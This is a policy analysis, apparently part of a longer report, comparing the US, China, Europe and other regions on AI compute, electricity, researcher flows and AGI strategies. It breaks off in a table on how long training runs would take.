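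A gigawatt of data center capacity costs less at Horinger than in the United States, but it provides much less computing power. Horinger has about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. An Nvidia Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s and draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so a gigawatt of Blackwell chips provides about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Huawei paid about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while an American company pays perhaps $40,000 to $60,000, depending on whether its gigawatt includes power for cooling.

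If they used Nvidia chips, all seven European centers together would have roughly 730,000 to 875,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 already has 1.1 million at one site. The four American companies spend as much as Europe's whole budget every two and a half weeks.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend over $1.5 trillion that year. Fifteen percent of that is over $225 billion. Von der Leyen has said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. That is closer to the right scale, but it covers much more than data centers, and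 nobody has yet committed the money.

### Electricity and grid delays

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the increase. That is a rise in average power from 55 to 114 gigawatts. Most of the growth will probably be in the United States and China. In 2025 the IEA expected data centers' annual use to rise between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 terawatt-hours in the United States, 175 in China and 45 in Europe.

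The IEA named delays in grid connections as one of the main limits on growth, Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A large data center may need new high-voltage lines, a substation and transformers, and the grid operator must study each application before approving the work. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. This is a particular problem for Europe because most of its AI computing power is in the Nordic countries.

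For AI companies, these delays matter much more than the price of electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $55 billion. Google says that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and the rest to data centers. If the buildings last 20 years, the site loses value at

(0.65 × $55 billion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $55 billion ÷ 20) ≈ $7 billion a year

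Running a one-gigawatt data center nonstop at $80 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.7 billion a year. Paying double for electricity would add another $0.7 billion, while leaving the finished site idle for a year would lose the company about $7 billion. Many developers therefore accept expensive power from their own gas turbines if it lets them start sooner. For the same reason, cheap electricity gives China only a small advantage.

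China's advantage is how quickly it adds power plants. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49. More than four-fifths of the Chinese additions were wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated power. If the new plants average a fifth of their rating, they supply 86 gigawatts. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts. Other Chinese users will take most of the new supply, but data centers need only a small part of it.

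China doesn't build data centers unusually fast. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, opened the first building in June 2025 and reached 170 megawatts in August 2026. The Gulf has been quicker. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced the campus for Stargate UAE in May 2025, and its first phase, which is larger than Horinger, was due 19 months later.

### Could electricity put China ahead?

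One argument is that the United States will run out of sites with enough electricity for its chips, while China can keep building. Part of this is already happening. Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion because other companies delivered data center capacity late.

But electricity helps China overtake only if chips stop being the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and a building due to open there in early 2028 with newer Huawei chips should use about 3.6. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each drawing perhaps 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the rack.

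Huawei: 880,000 × 2.1 to 3.6 kW ≈ 2 to 3 gigawatts

Nvidia: 5,900,000 × 2 to 2.5 kW ≈ 12 to 15 gigawatts

China could power Huawei's entire output with a few percent of what it adds to its grid in a year, so more electricity would not help a Chinese developer that has no more chips to plug in. The United States is short of electricity, but the shortage would have to be extreme to erase its lead. About 78% of all new compute went to the United States in early 2026. If the same share of Nvidia's output goes there, that is 18 million H100-equivalents, while all Chinese chipmakers together will make about 1.1 million. American companies would have to leave more than nine-tenths of their new Nvidia chips unplugged before China's own production matched the rest. If imports and smuggling tripled China's supply, they would still have to leave about four-fifths unplugged.

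Money doesn't limit the use of Chinese chips this year either. At Horinger's price, buying and housing all of Huawei's 2026 output would cost about $70 billion, half of what China's companies plan to spend. But Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Even at a third of Horinger's price, the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 would cost $310 billion to $470 billion, more than twice the companies' 2026 budgets.

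The electricity argument is much stronger for that scenario. The IEA's projection implies that AI facilities worldwide will add only about 9 gigawatts of average demand a year until 2030, roughly what Nvidia's 2026 chips alone might draw in normal use. If the IEA is right, many American chips will have to wait for power. If American chips in 2030 need 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, half of what Blackwell needs, the United States would have to connect 5 to 7 gigawatts a year to match the optimistic estimate of Huawei's output. It should be able to do that, but the margin is no longer enormous. If American grids have a few bad years, China could add more compute in a year than the United States, although it would still be starting from a much smaller stock of chips.

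American companies can also build where power is easier to get, as OpenAI is doing in the Emirates. A system that OpenAI trained there would still count as American. If power ran short at home, American companies would probably move some training runs abroad well before the shortage allowed a Chinese developer to take the lead.

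## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

China has plenty of AI researchers, though it is short of advanced chips. In 2025, 41% of leading AI researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. In 2022, the United States led by 46% to 27%. China's lead may overstate its strength, because the count relies on published papers and the best American companies publish little.

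### Whom to count

Estimates of how many AI researchers work in the United States range from 14,000 to about 220,000. The lower figure comes from the data firm Digital Science, which counted 51,000 in China, 凤凰网 reported in November 2026. Stanford HAI's higher figure includes people with a public record of AI papers, datasets or models. Stanford HAI found more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, but its data leave out China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* gives a lower count for China than Digital Science, 30,000.

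A region's total number of AI researchers is a poor guide to whether it can build a frontier model. The ten Western European countries in Stanford HAI's data have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors, three-quarters as many as the United States, yet Europe's best models trail China's. Most studies therefore look at a smaller group, researchers who publish at NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions.

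Analysts seldom know where researchers were born, so they assign each one to the country of their first degree. This counts a Beijing native with a bachelor's degree from MIT as American. First degrees are useful for judging the future supply of researchers, but where people work now is a better guide to who could build a transformative system soon.

NeurIPS papers probably make China look stronger than it is at the frontier. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. Staff lists would avoid this problem, but few are public. Of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one Chinese degree, though the list included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team, half of its researchers were from China. Among NeurIPS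 authors at American institutions, about 35% have a Chinese first degree, and as many have an American one.

### One dataset with two leaders

NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that they report their own careers on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions. Carnegie could trace 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer.

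| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 57% | 13% | China |
| Work there now | 41% | 34% | China |
| Stayed after a first degree there | 69% | 89% | United States |
| Net gain of researchers | −1,729 | +2,145 | United States |

Carnegie dates the net gain to 2025, but it appears to cover whole careers. Subtracting the share who studied in the United States from the share who work there gives nearly the same number:

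(34% − 13%) × 10,280 ≈ 2,160

The table also shows that China staffs its labs almost entirely with its own graduates, while the United States relies mostly on graduates from other countries. If 89% of American-educated researchers stayed in the United States, those who stayed make up about 12% of the sample, or a third of everyone working in the country. The same calculation for China gives 39% of the sample, or about 95% of everyone working there.

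That makes the American position more fragile. If The Economist's 35% also holds for Carnegie's sample, Chinese-educated researchers in the United States are about 12% of the total. If all of them moved to China, its share would rise to 53% and the American share would fall to 22%. Nothing like that is happening, but China has too few foreign researchers to suffer a similar loss.

About half of China's gain since 2022 came from having more Chinese-educated researchers at NeurIPS, and the other half from a larger share of them staying in China. In 2022, 46% of the researchers had a Chinese first degree and 57% of those worked in China, so 26% of all the researchers had both studied and worked there. By 2025 that figure had risen to 39%. It would have been 32% if the share staying had remained at 57%.

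MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, produced the 2022 figures in an earlier edition of the study. Its sample was much smaller, so some of the shift may be due to chance. Still, The Economist separately analyzed 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and also put China ahead, by 37% to 32%. Grouping its country counts by region gives Western Europe about 16%, the rest of Asia-Pacific about 10% and the Global South about 3%, nearly half of it in Israel. South Korea had slightly more top researchers than Britain, and India and the United Arab Emirates had 28 each.

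### Arrivals, returns and losses

The United States still gains AI researchers from other countries, but far more slowly than it used to. Stanford HAI's 12-month rolling average of net flow (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI also reports in its summary that the number of people moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, but its chart shows only net flow, which would also fall if arrivals held steady and more people left. The figures are probably monthly, in which case the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, on a base of 220,000. At that scale, the slowdown would take many years to change which country has the most researchers.

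Most of Europe's losses of AI researchers are not recent. Carnegie found that only 60% of researchers with a European first degree still work in Europe, and its ranking of top institutions no longer includes ETH Zurich or Oxford. But current flows are close to balanced in Stanford HAI's data. Germany is losing researchers slowly (−2.4), Britain is gaining them (+5.2), and the ten Western European countries together have a small net gain. South Korea keeps 77% of the researchers it educates, and one of its universities, KAIST, now ranks third in the world in Carnegie's study.

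India had the largest net loss in Stanford HAI's data, at −16.9. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) concluded that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, though again the data omit China. India has a very large workforce with AI skills, and the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that it produces more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States. Very few of those graduates do leading research in India, and no Indian institution appears in Carnegie's ranking.

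Among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. Some returnees it interviewed preferred America's research environment and complained about long hours at Chinese companies, but had moved home for jobs, interesting work and family.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led Johnston and Zegart, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, to study where its staff had trained. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, they traced the backgrounds of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

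The update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek V4, for a total of 356 authors. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Across all 356 authors, the share would be 65% if the other 85 had all stayed in China and 41% if they had all worked or studied abroad. Another 80 authors had held an American affiliation at some point. They were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China.

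The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. Hoover found that only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. Both findings can be true because a research visit or job abroad gives someone a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree, and the two groups may not contain the same people.

These studies are good evidence that China can train frontier researchers by itself, but much weaker evidence that the United States can't keep the Chinese researchers it trains. Hoover draws both conclusions, and bases the second on its finding that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But people who write DeepSeek's papers are likely to live in China, and the sample excludes Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI.

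*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The sample is small and includes only people who had already settled in, so it can't show whether today's students will stay as often. It does suggest that there has been no mass return to China.

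### Visas, grants and travel limits

The United States has made it harder for foreign researchers to come. A 2020 order bars some Chinese graduate students, and Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, wants Washington to repeal it. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

The government also wants to charge more for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 for every petition under the annual quota. The proposal came two months after a federal judge ruled a similar charge unlawful (Stan, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). The largest AI developers could easily pay. Fees for 1,000 researchers would total about $103 million, roughly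 what Anthropic spends on computing power and related infrastructure in a day. The fee would be a bigger obstacle for startups and for graduates looking for a first job.

China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Its Qiming Plan pays returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year and helps with housing. These offers have attracted few Americans. In Carnegie's data, 30 Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022.

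Beijing has also reportedly discouraged some AI leaders from traveling to the United States. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes how travel scrutiny, security reviews and visa rules have made careers that span the two countries less certain. It isn't known how many moves this has prevented.

European schemes to attract researchers are modest. The European Commission's Choose Europe program has €500 million for researchers in every field from 2025 to 2027, and Britain has a £54 million Global Talent Fund. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with PhDs fell 19%, with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe. The European schemes may be working, or tighter American rules may be sending people elsewhere.

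The effect of American visa policy is equally hard to isolate. Carnegie says more Chinese researchers are staying in China probably because of tighter visa rules and a better job market at home, but it didn't measure either effect. In The Economist's data, the share who stayed rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The rise was fastest just after the 2020 order, but the pandemic closed borders in the same years, so the timing doesn't show whether the order caused it. A convincing study would compare researchers who got a visa with similar ones who were refused. Even if visa rules explained the whole increase in staying since 2022, they would account for only about half of China's gain, since the rest came from an increase in Chinese graduates.

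### Does talent still decide who is first?

On one view, the main bottleneck is a few hundred people with tacit knowledge, which researchers learn by working together and rarely write down. It might include how to rescue a failing training run, or which small experiments will still work at a hundred times the scale. If so, counts of 10,000 authors are weak evidence of who will be first, and moves by a handful of these people could matter more than all other moves combined.

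Moonshot AI is the best example. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2019 and turned down an American career to start a company in China. Moonshot later built Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of July 2026. DeepSeek depends on a small core of people, since the same 31 worked on all seven of its main papers while hundreds of others came and went.

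Meta's results show that compute isn't enough to build a leading model. Its AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in July 2026 its best model was well behind Anthropic's and only level with Z.ai's, though Z.ai has far less money. Meta had also recruited star researchers by then, so hiring talent doesn't bring quick results either.

But Chinese labs are only four to eight months behind on broad tests, and they should be years behind if a few hundred people in California held a decisive secret. Tacit knowledge evidently spreads through papers, returning researchers or distillation. It may spread more slowly in future. Li, an analyst at the Singaporean institute RSIS, told CNA that elite researchers can still cross borders, but that students and mid-career engineers are becoming less mobile, which stops tacit knowledge from moving.

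The opposing view is that AI will do more and more of the research, so compute will replace people and present leads will grow. Some arithmetic shows why headcounts could stop mattering. By the rule of thumb for running a model, one H100 can generate about 200 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model. If an AI researcher "thinks" at 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people speak, one chip can run 20 copies. Then 1% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run

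17,400 chips × 20 ≈ 350,000 copies

That is seven times Digital Science's count of all the AI researchers in China. The estimate depends on efficient chips and, more importantly, on a model that can do all of a researcher's work. China could also run several hundred thousand copies on 1% of its compute, so neither country would be short of researchers. Research would be limited by the compute available for testing ideas, and American developers have much more compute.

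A lead can then help a developer pull further ahead. Suppose two developers each gain 24 points a year on some index and one is 12 points behind, a lag of six months. If automated research raises the leader's pace to 36 points a year while the follower stays at 24, the gap after a year is 24 points. The follower is then where the leader was eight months earlier, and needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level.

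Benchmarks so far show little sign that automating AI research is widening the American lead, since Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index were rising faster than American ones until mid-2026. One reason may be that Chinese labs also have good coding models. If their tools are only a few months behind, automation speeds up research in both countries. The American advantage would become much larger if American companies kept their best research models private.

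Both views could be right at different times. AI will probably take over routine coding and experiments before it can choose which ideas deserve a large training run, so a large pool of ordinary researchers should lose value earlier than a small group with good judgment. That would hurt China more, because its clearest advantage is how many researchers it has. Those researchers could still make a Chinese system more likely to be first if AI research continues to depend on people for another decade or more, long enough for China's chip supply to improve.

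## What each region is trying to build

Most organizations that say they are trying to build AGI and have enough chips to attempt it are American companies. A few Chinese developers have the same goal, although their government talks much more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. Elsewhere, governments mostly want "sovereign AI", meaning models or computing power under their own control. A country can achieve that without coming near the frontier, so spending on sovereign AI may add little to a region's chance of being first.

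### The United States

OpenAI and Google DeepMind name AGI as their goal, and Meta calls its AI lab Superintelligence Labs. In a post about competition with China, Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. Many leaders of these companies believe that larger models, more data and more compute will keep producing predictable gains. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if these leaders are right, AI could surpass people in every field within three to five years. Other researchers are more skeptical.

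The companies also broadly agree on a method called recursive self-improvement, in which they train models to write code and do AI research, then use those models to build better ones. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI to be able to build its own successor by 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. This method suits the United States, which has most of the compute that automated researchers would need.

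The federal government isn't building AGI itself and has contributed mainly by restricting China's access to chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains how that policy came about. After the release of ChatGPT, senior Biden officials grew worried about AGI. Many people in Washington came to believe that it was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. The Trump administration has kept the language of a race, titling part of its July 2025 policy package "Winning the Race", as China-US Focus notes.

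Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it will be "all over" if America loses AI to China. Sheehan added that nuclear security experts find it hard to believe that superintelligence would leave the United States permanently helpless. Still, the idea influences the advice Washington receives. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

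American developers benefit from these warnings about China. Anthropic's post calls for tighter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. This interest makes the companies' warnings weak evidence of what China intends, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

The most plausible way for the United States to build transformative AI first is to continue on its current course. Probably only a large shock would prevent that, such as a war over Taiwan or a long safety pause that China didn't match. The United States would also lose much of its advantage if language models turned out to be the wrong route to AGI.

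### China

#### What the government wants

CNAS considered four interpretations of China's aims and concluded that the country's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley and may never be. Other analysts tend to favor a single interpretation.

Many analysts think Beijing wants useful AI and has little interest in AGI. Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Their main policy, the "AI+" plan of August 2025, promotes AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a Politburo study session from April 2025 that called for a focus on applications. It also quotes Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asks why Xi Jinping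 has reacted so calmly, since he should find even a narrow American lead nearly intolerable if he believed what American labs say about AI. One obvious explanation is that he doesn't believe it.

The opposing view is that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy without much publicity. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the AI+ plan, which has milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, ties frontier models to industrial upgrading so that applications and AGI support each other. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government also promises to "explore pathways toward the development" of AGI.

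The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and in official documents from 2017 it could safely be read as general-purpose AI. Qian points out that the new plan lists it separately from general-purpose models, so this time it probably means AGI. But the plan's executive summary omits the term, and the plan calls only for exploring AGI, which is far from racing to build it. The Politburo session is ambiguous too. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the leaders there, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it.

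#### What the developers want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been the clearest about his aims. In May 2026 he spoke to investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg hadn't verified it. But an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it to two Chinese journalists, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). The South China Morning Post had already reported in June that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. The transcript is therefore probably genuine, at least in outline.

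Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" toward AGI and treats its products as byproducts. He sets prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in ten months, though he thinks he could charge more without losing much demand. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) lists his steps to AGI. Continual learning follows step-by-step reasoning and agents, and lets a model learn on the job as an employee does. Models then develop their own successors, and robots come last. In a plan very close to the American one, Liang wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful above all to its own developers, which he called the fastest way to AGI.

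Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot AI, like DeepSeek, names AGI as its goal, and that other labs talk about self-improving AI on earnings calls. He called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI so seriously. The heads of Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba have all described routes to human-level AI or beyond. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, disagrees with this emphasis and thinks China should use AI for practical development.

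#### Is China really not pursuing AGI?

*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) expresses a common view, but it compares the Chinese government's strategy with the ambitions of private American companies. Comparing Chinese companies with American ones gives a different answer.

What companies do is better evidence of their aims than what their founders say about AGI, because founders who need money have good reasons to talk about it. Z.ai's chief executive did so just before his company listed its shares. MiniMax, which Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published a system that feeds its agents' experience back into training and found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organization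 described this as recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched for that phrase would miss both.

Liang also put about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which helps him keep control of its direction. A state AI fund took part as well (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*), but Liang was the largest investor.

The claim therefore seems wrong about several leading Chinese developers but mostly right about the government. Brookings describes China's AI companies as "playing a different game", which fits the ones focused on applications much better than it fits DeepSeek. But a lab can pursue AGI without trying to reach it first, and Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security.

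#### How China could be first

Liang thinks the gap with the United States comes from resources and hardly at all from talent. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports that he put DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and its lag at 12 to 18 months. Benchmarks suggest a shorter lag of four to eight months for China's best models. He also said DeepSeek was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the compute. The actual fraction may be smaller, since Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 87 times DeepSeek's 20,000.

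Beijing could help by giving one developer far more Chinese chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them, and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, found this technically feasible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, so the rule of thumb for training compute applies to the active parameters:

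6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The final training run for Kimi K3, a much better model, may have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete such a run in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on failures and utilization. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips would need about five days. The final run may account for a fifth or less of a model's total compute, because developers first test many designs and train smaller versions. Cunningham therefore thinks the whole development program would need 50,000 to 100,000 Huawei chips for much of a year.

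That is only 3% to 7% of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could run several such programs, but they would only reproduce a model like K3. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could do about 160 times as much computing as K3's final run used. To lead, Beijing would probably have to give one lab a large share of the country's chips, and China would need many more chips.

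Another path to AGI is through robots. Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires a body, because an AI has to act in the physical world and learn from the results. Local governments already pay for training grounds where hundreds of robots practice real tasks. Chang, Weber and Chou (2025) document state support for this approach both as a business and as a path to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that choosing the wrong path could put the United States at a disadvantage. If intelligence does require a body, China's factories would matter more and its chip shortage less.

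Qian suspects the shortage is one reason the theory appeals to Chinese researchers. The plans of China's best-known lab are also evidence against the theory, since Liang puts robots last and thinks models of the physical world have little to do with the limits of intelligence. Robots could still matter for transformative AI even if AGI doesn't need them. A system that replaced only office workers might fall short of an industrial revolution, and a country with millions of capable robots could be the first to go further.

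### Western Europe

European governments mainly want to avoid depending on foreign AI that could be cut off. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, sells models that companies and governments can run on their own machines. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a 2024 interview that he didn't believe in AGI. Mistral might still build very capable systems, but its business doesn't depend on being first.

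DeepMind has pursued AGI since its founders started it in London in 2010, so one of the world's most serious attempts is partly taking place in Western Europe. But this report counts DeepMind's models as American, and Britain could count as the first to build transformative AI only if many of the lab's researchers left Google and found somewhere else to train models. Finding the compute would be the hard part, because DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and all of Europe has roughly a million.

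A joint public laboratory could try to fill that gap. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council on similar lines. So far the European Commission has launched a much smaller pilot program, RAISE, a virtual institute for scientists who use AI. It started in November 2025 with about €107 million.

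A real joint laboratory could pay for training runs that no single member state would fund. But it would need new chips almost every year, so its members could not take years to agree on each purchase, as CERN's members could with a machine. Governments would presumably also argue over where to put the chips. The laboratory would also have to offer researchers enough compute that they would turn down American labs.

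In the default scenario of the compute forecast behind Europe 2031, Europe's share of world AI compute rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just over 5% by 2031, when the United States has a little under 70%. In the hopeful epilogue, a determined effort raises Europe's share to 15%. About nine percentage points of the gain come from the American share, but the United States still has around four times as much compute as Europe. The extra compute is also meant as a defence, since foreign governments would hesitate to restrict access for a continent that owned so much of it. Most of the new sites would open in 2030 or 2031, which would be too late if Anthropic is right about 2028.

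*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one that is more favorable to Europe. In it, larger models stop getting much better, American investment dries up, and the top company in one EU country almost matches the leaders by the end of 2025. That didn't happen. In another scenario, compute is decisive and Europe stalls. Even the favorable scenario wouldn't do much to help Europe build transformative AI first. If larger models stop improving, a country can catch up more easily, but there may be no transformative system for anyone to build.

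### Japan and South Korea

South Korea has an unusually explicit national model program. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by LG, SK Telecom, Naver, NC AI and Upstage, to build models from scratch with government support. The ministry eliminates teams at regular reviews, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model. The program's target is 95% of the performance of the best recent foreign models, which a team could meet without ever taking the lead.

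Japan's economy ministry has subsidized computing power for local developers since 2024 through a program called GENIAC. In late 2025 Japanese media reported a larger plan, in which a new company backed by SoftBank, the AI firm Preferred Networks and others would build a trillion-parameter model for uses that include robots. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, talks enthusiastically about superintelligence, but he has put far more money into OpenAI than into any Japanese model. His investment in AGI therefore mainly strengthens the United States.

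Neither country seems likely to lead by building larger language models than American companies do. Both have strong robotics industries, so they would benefit if Chinese scientists are right that AI needs a body. South Korea could also use its high-bandwidth memory to bargain for more chips or early access to American models. That might make it a well-supplied customer, but an American company would still have built the transformative AI.

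### The Global South

India's government chose the startup Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a sovereign model and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. The aim was a model that works well in Indian languages and is cheap enough for public services. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 180 days, they could do

4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much compute as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3's final run, so in principle India gave one startup enough for the last step in building a near-frontier model. But the largest model Sarvam presented in February 2026 was much smaller than K3, with 105 billion parameters. Sarvam lacked the compute for all the experiments that come before a final run, and it probably also lacked people who had done such a run before. To lead, India would have to concentrate far more chips in one lab and persuade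 many of its best researchers to come home.

The Gulf states have money and sites for data centers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon models in 2023, one of which was briefly among the best open-weight models. Since then, the Emirates' largest commitments have been partnerships such as Stargate UAE. These give the Gulf income and perhaps early access, but OpenAI decides what to train. A Gulf state that wanted to be first would have to recruit an entire frontier lab and reserve its chips for that lab. The US government could block this by refusing export licenses.

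Poorer countries have made or received proposals to share computing power. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to help them get compute and data. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali backed a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Shared computing centers could train researchers and support models for local languages. They would be much less useful for a frontier model, which needs most of its chips in one place and under one developer's control.

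*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that countries that can't build a frontier model may still be able to influence those that do. Abungu and colleagues observe that companies in rich countries and China do nearly all the development, while poorer countries are especially exposed to the effects. Many of these poorer countries depend on cheap labor, and foreign companies could automate the call centers and IT services they now run there. Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make armed conflicts more destructive and authoritarian governments harder to remove. They conclude that everyone who cares about people in these countries should use whatever means they have to influence how highly capable AI develops.

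These countries, however, have little bargaining power, according to the same paper. That power is also very unevenly spread. India has a huge market and many of the world's engineers, and the Gulf has capital. Most African and Latin American governments have less to withhold, though they could coordinate their rules for foreign AI products or their votes in international bodies. None of this would let them build a transformative system first, but it might affect the terms on which they can use one.

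### What a much cheaper method would change

Nearly every region outside the United States would have a better chance of building transformative AI first if someone found a way to train models with far less compute. Suppose a transformative system takes 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, and a new method cuts this to 10²⁶. Nobody knows the true figures. The table assumes that each site's chips reach 40% of their peak speed and all work on a single training run.

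| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,100,000 | 9 months | 3 days |
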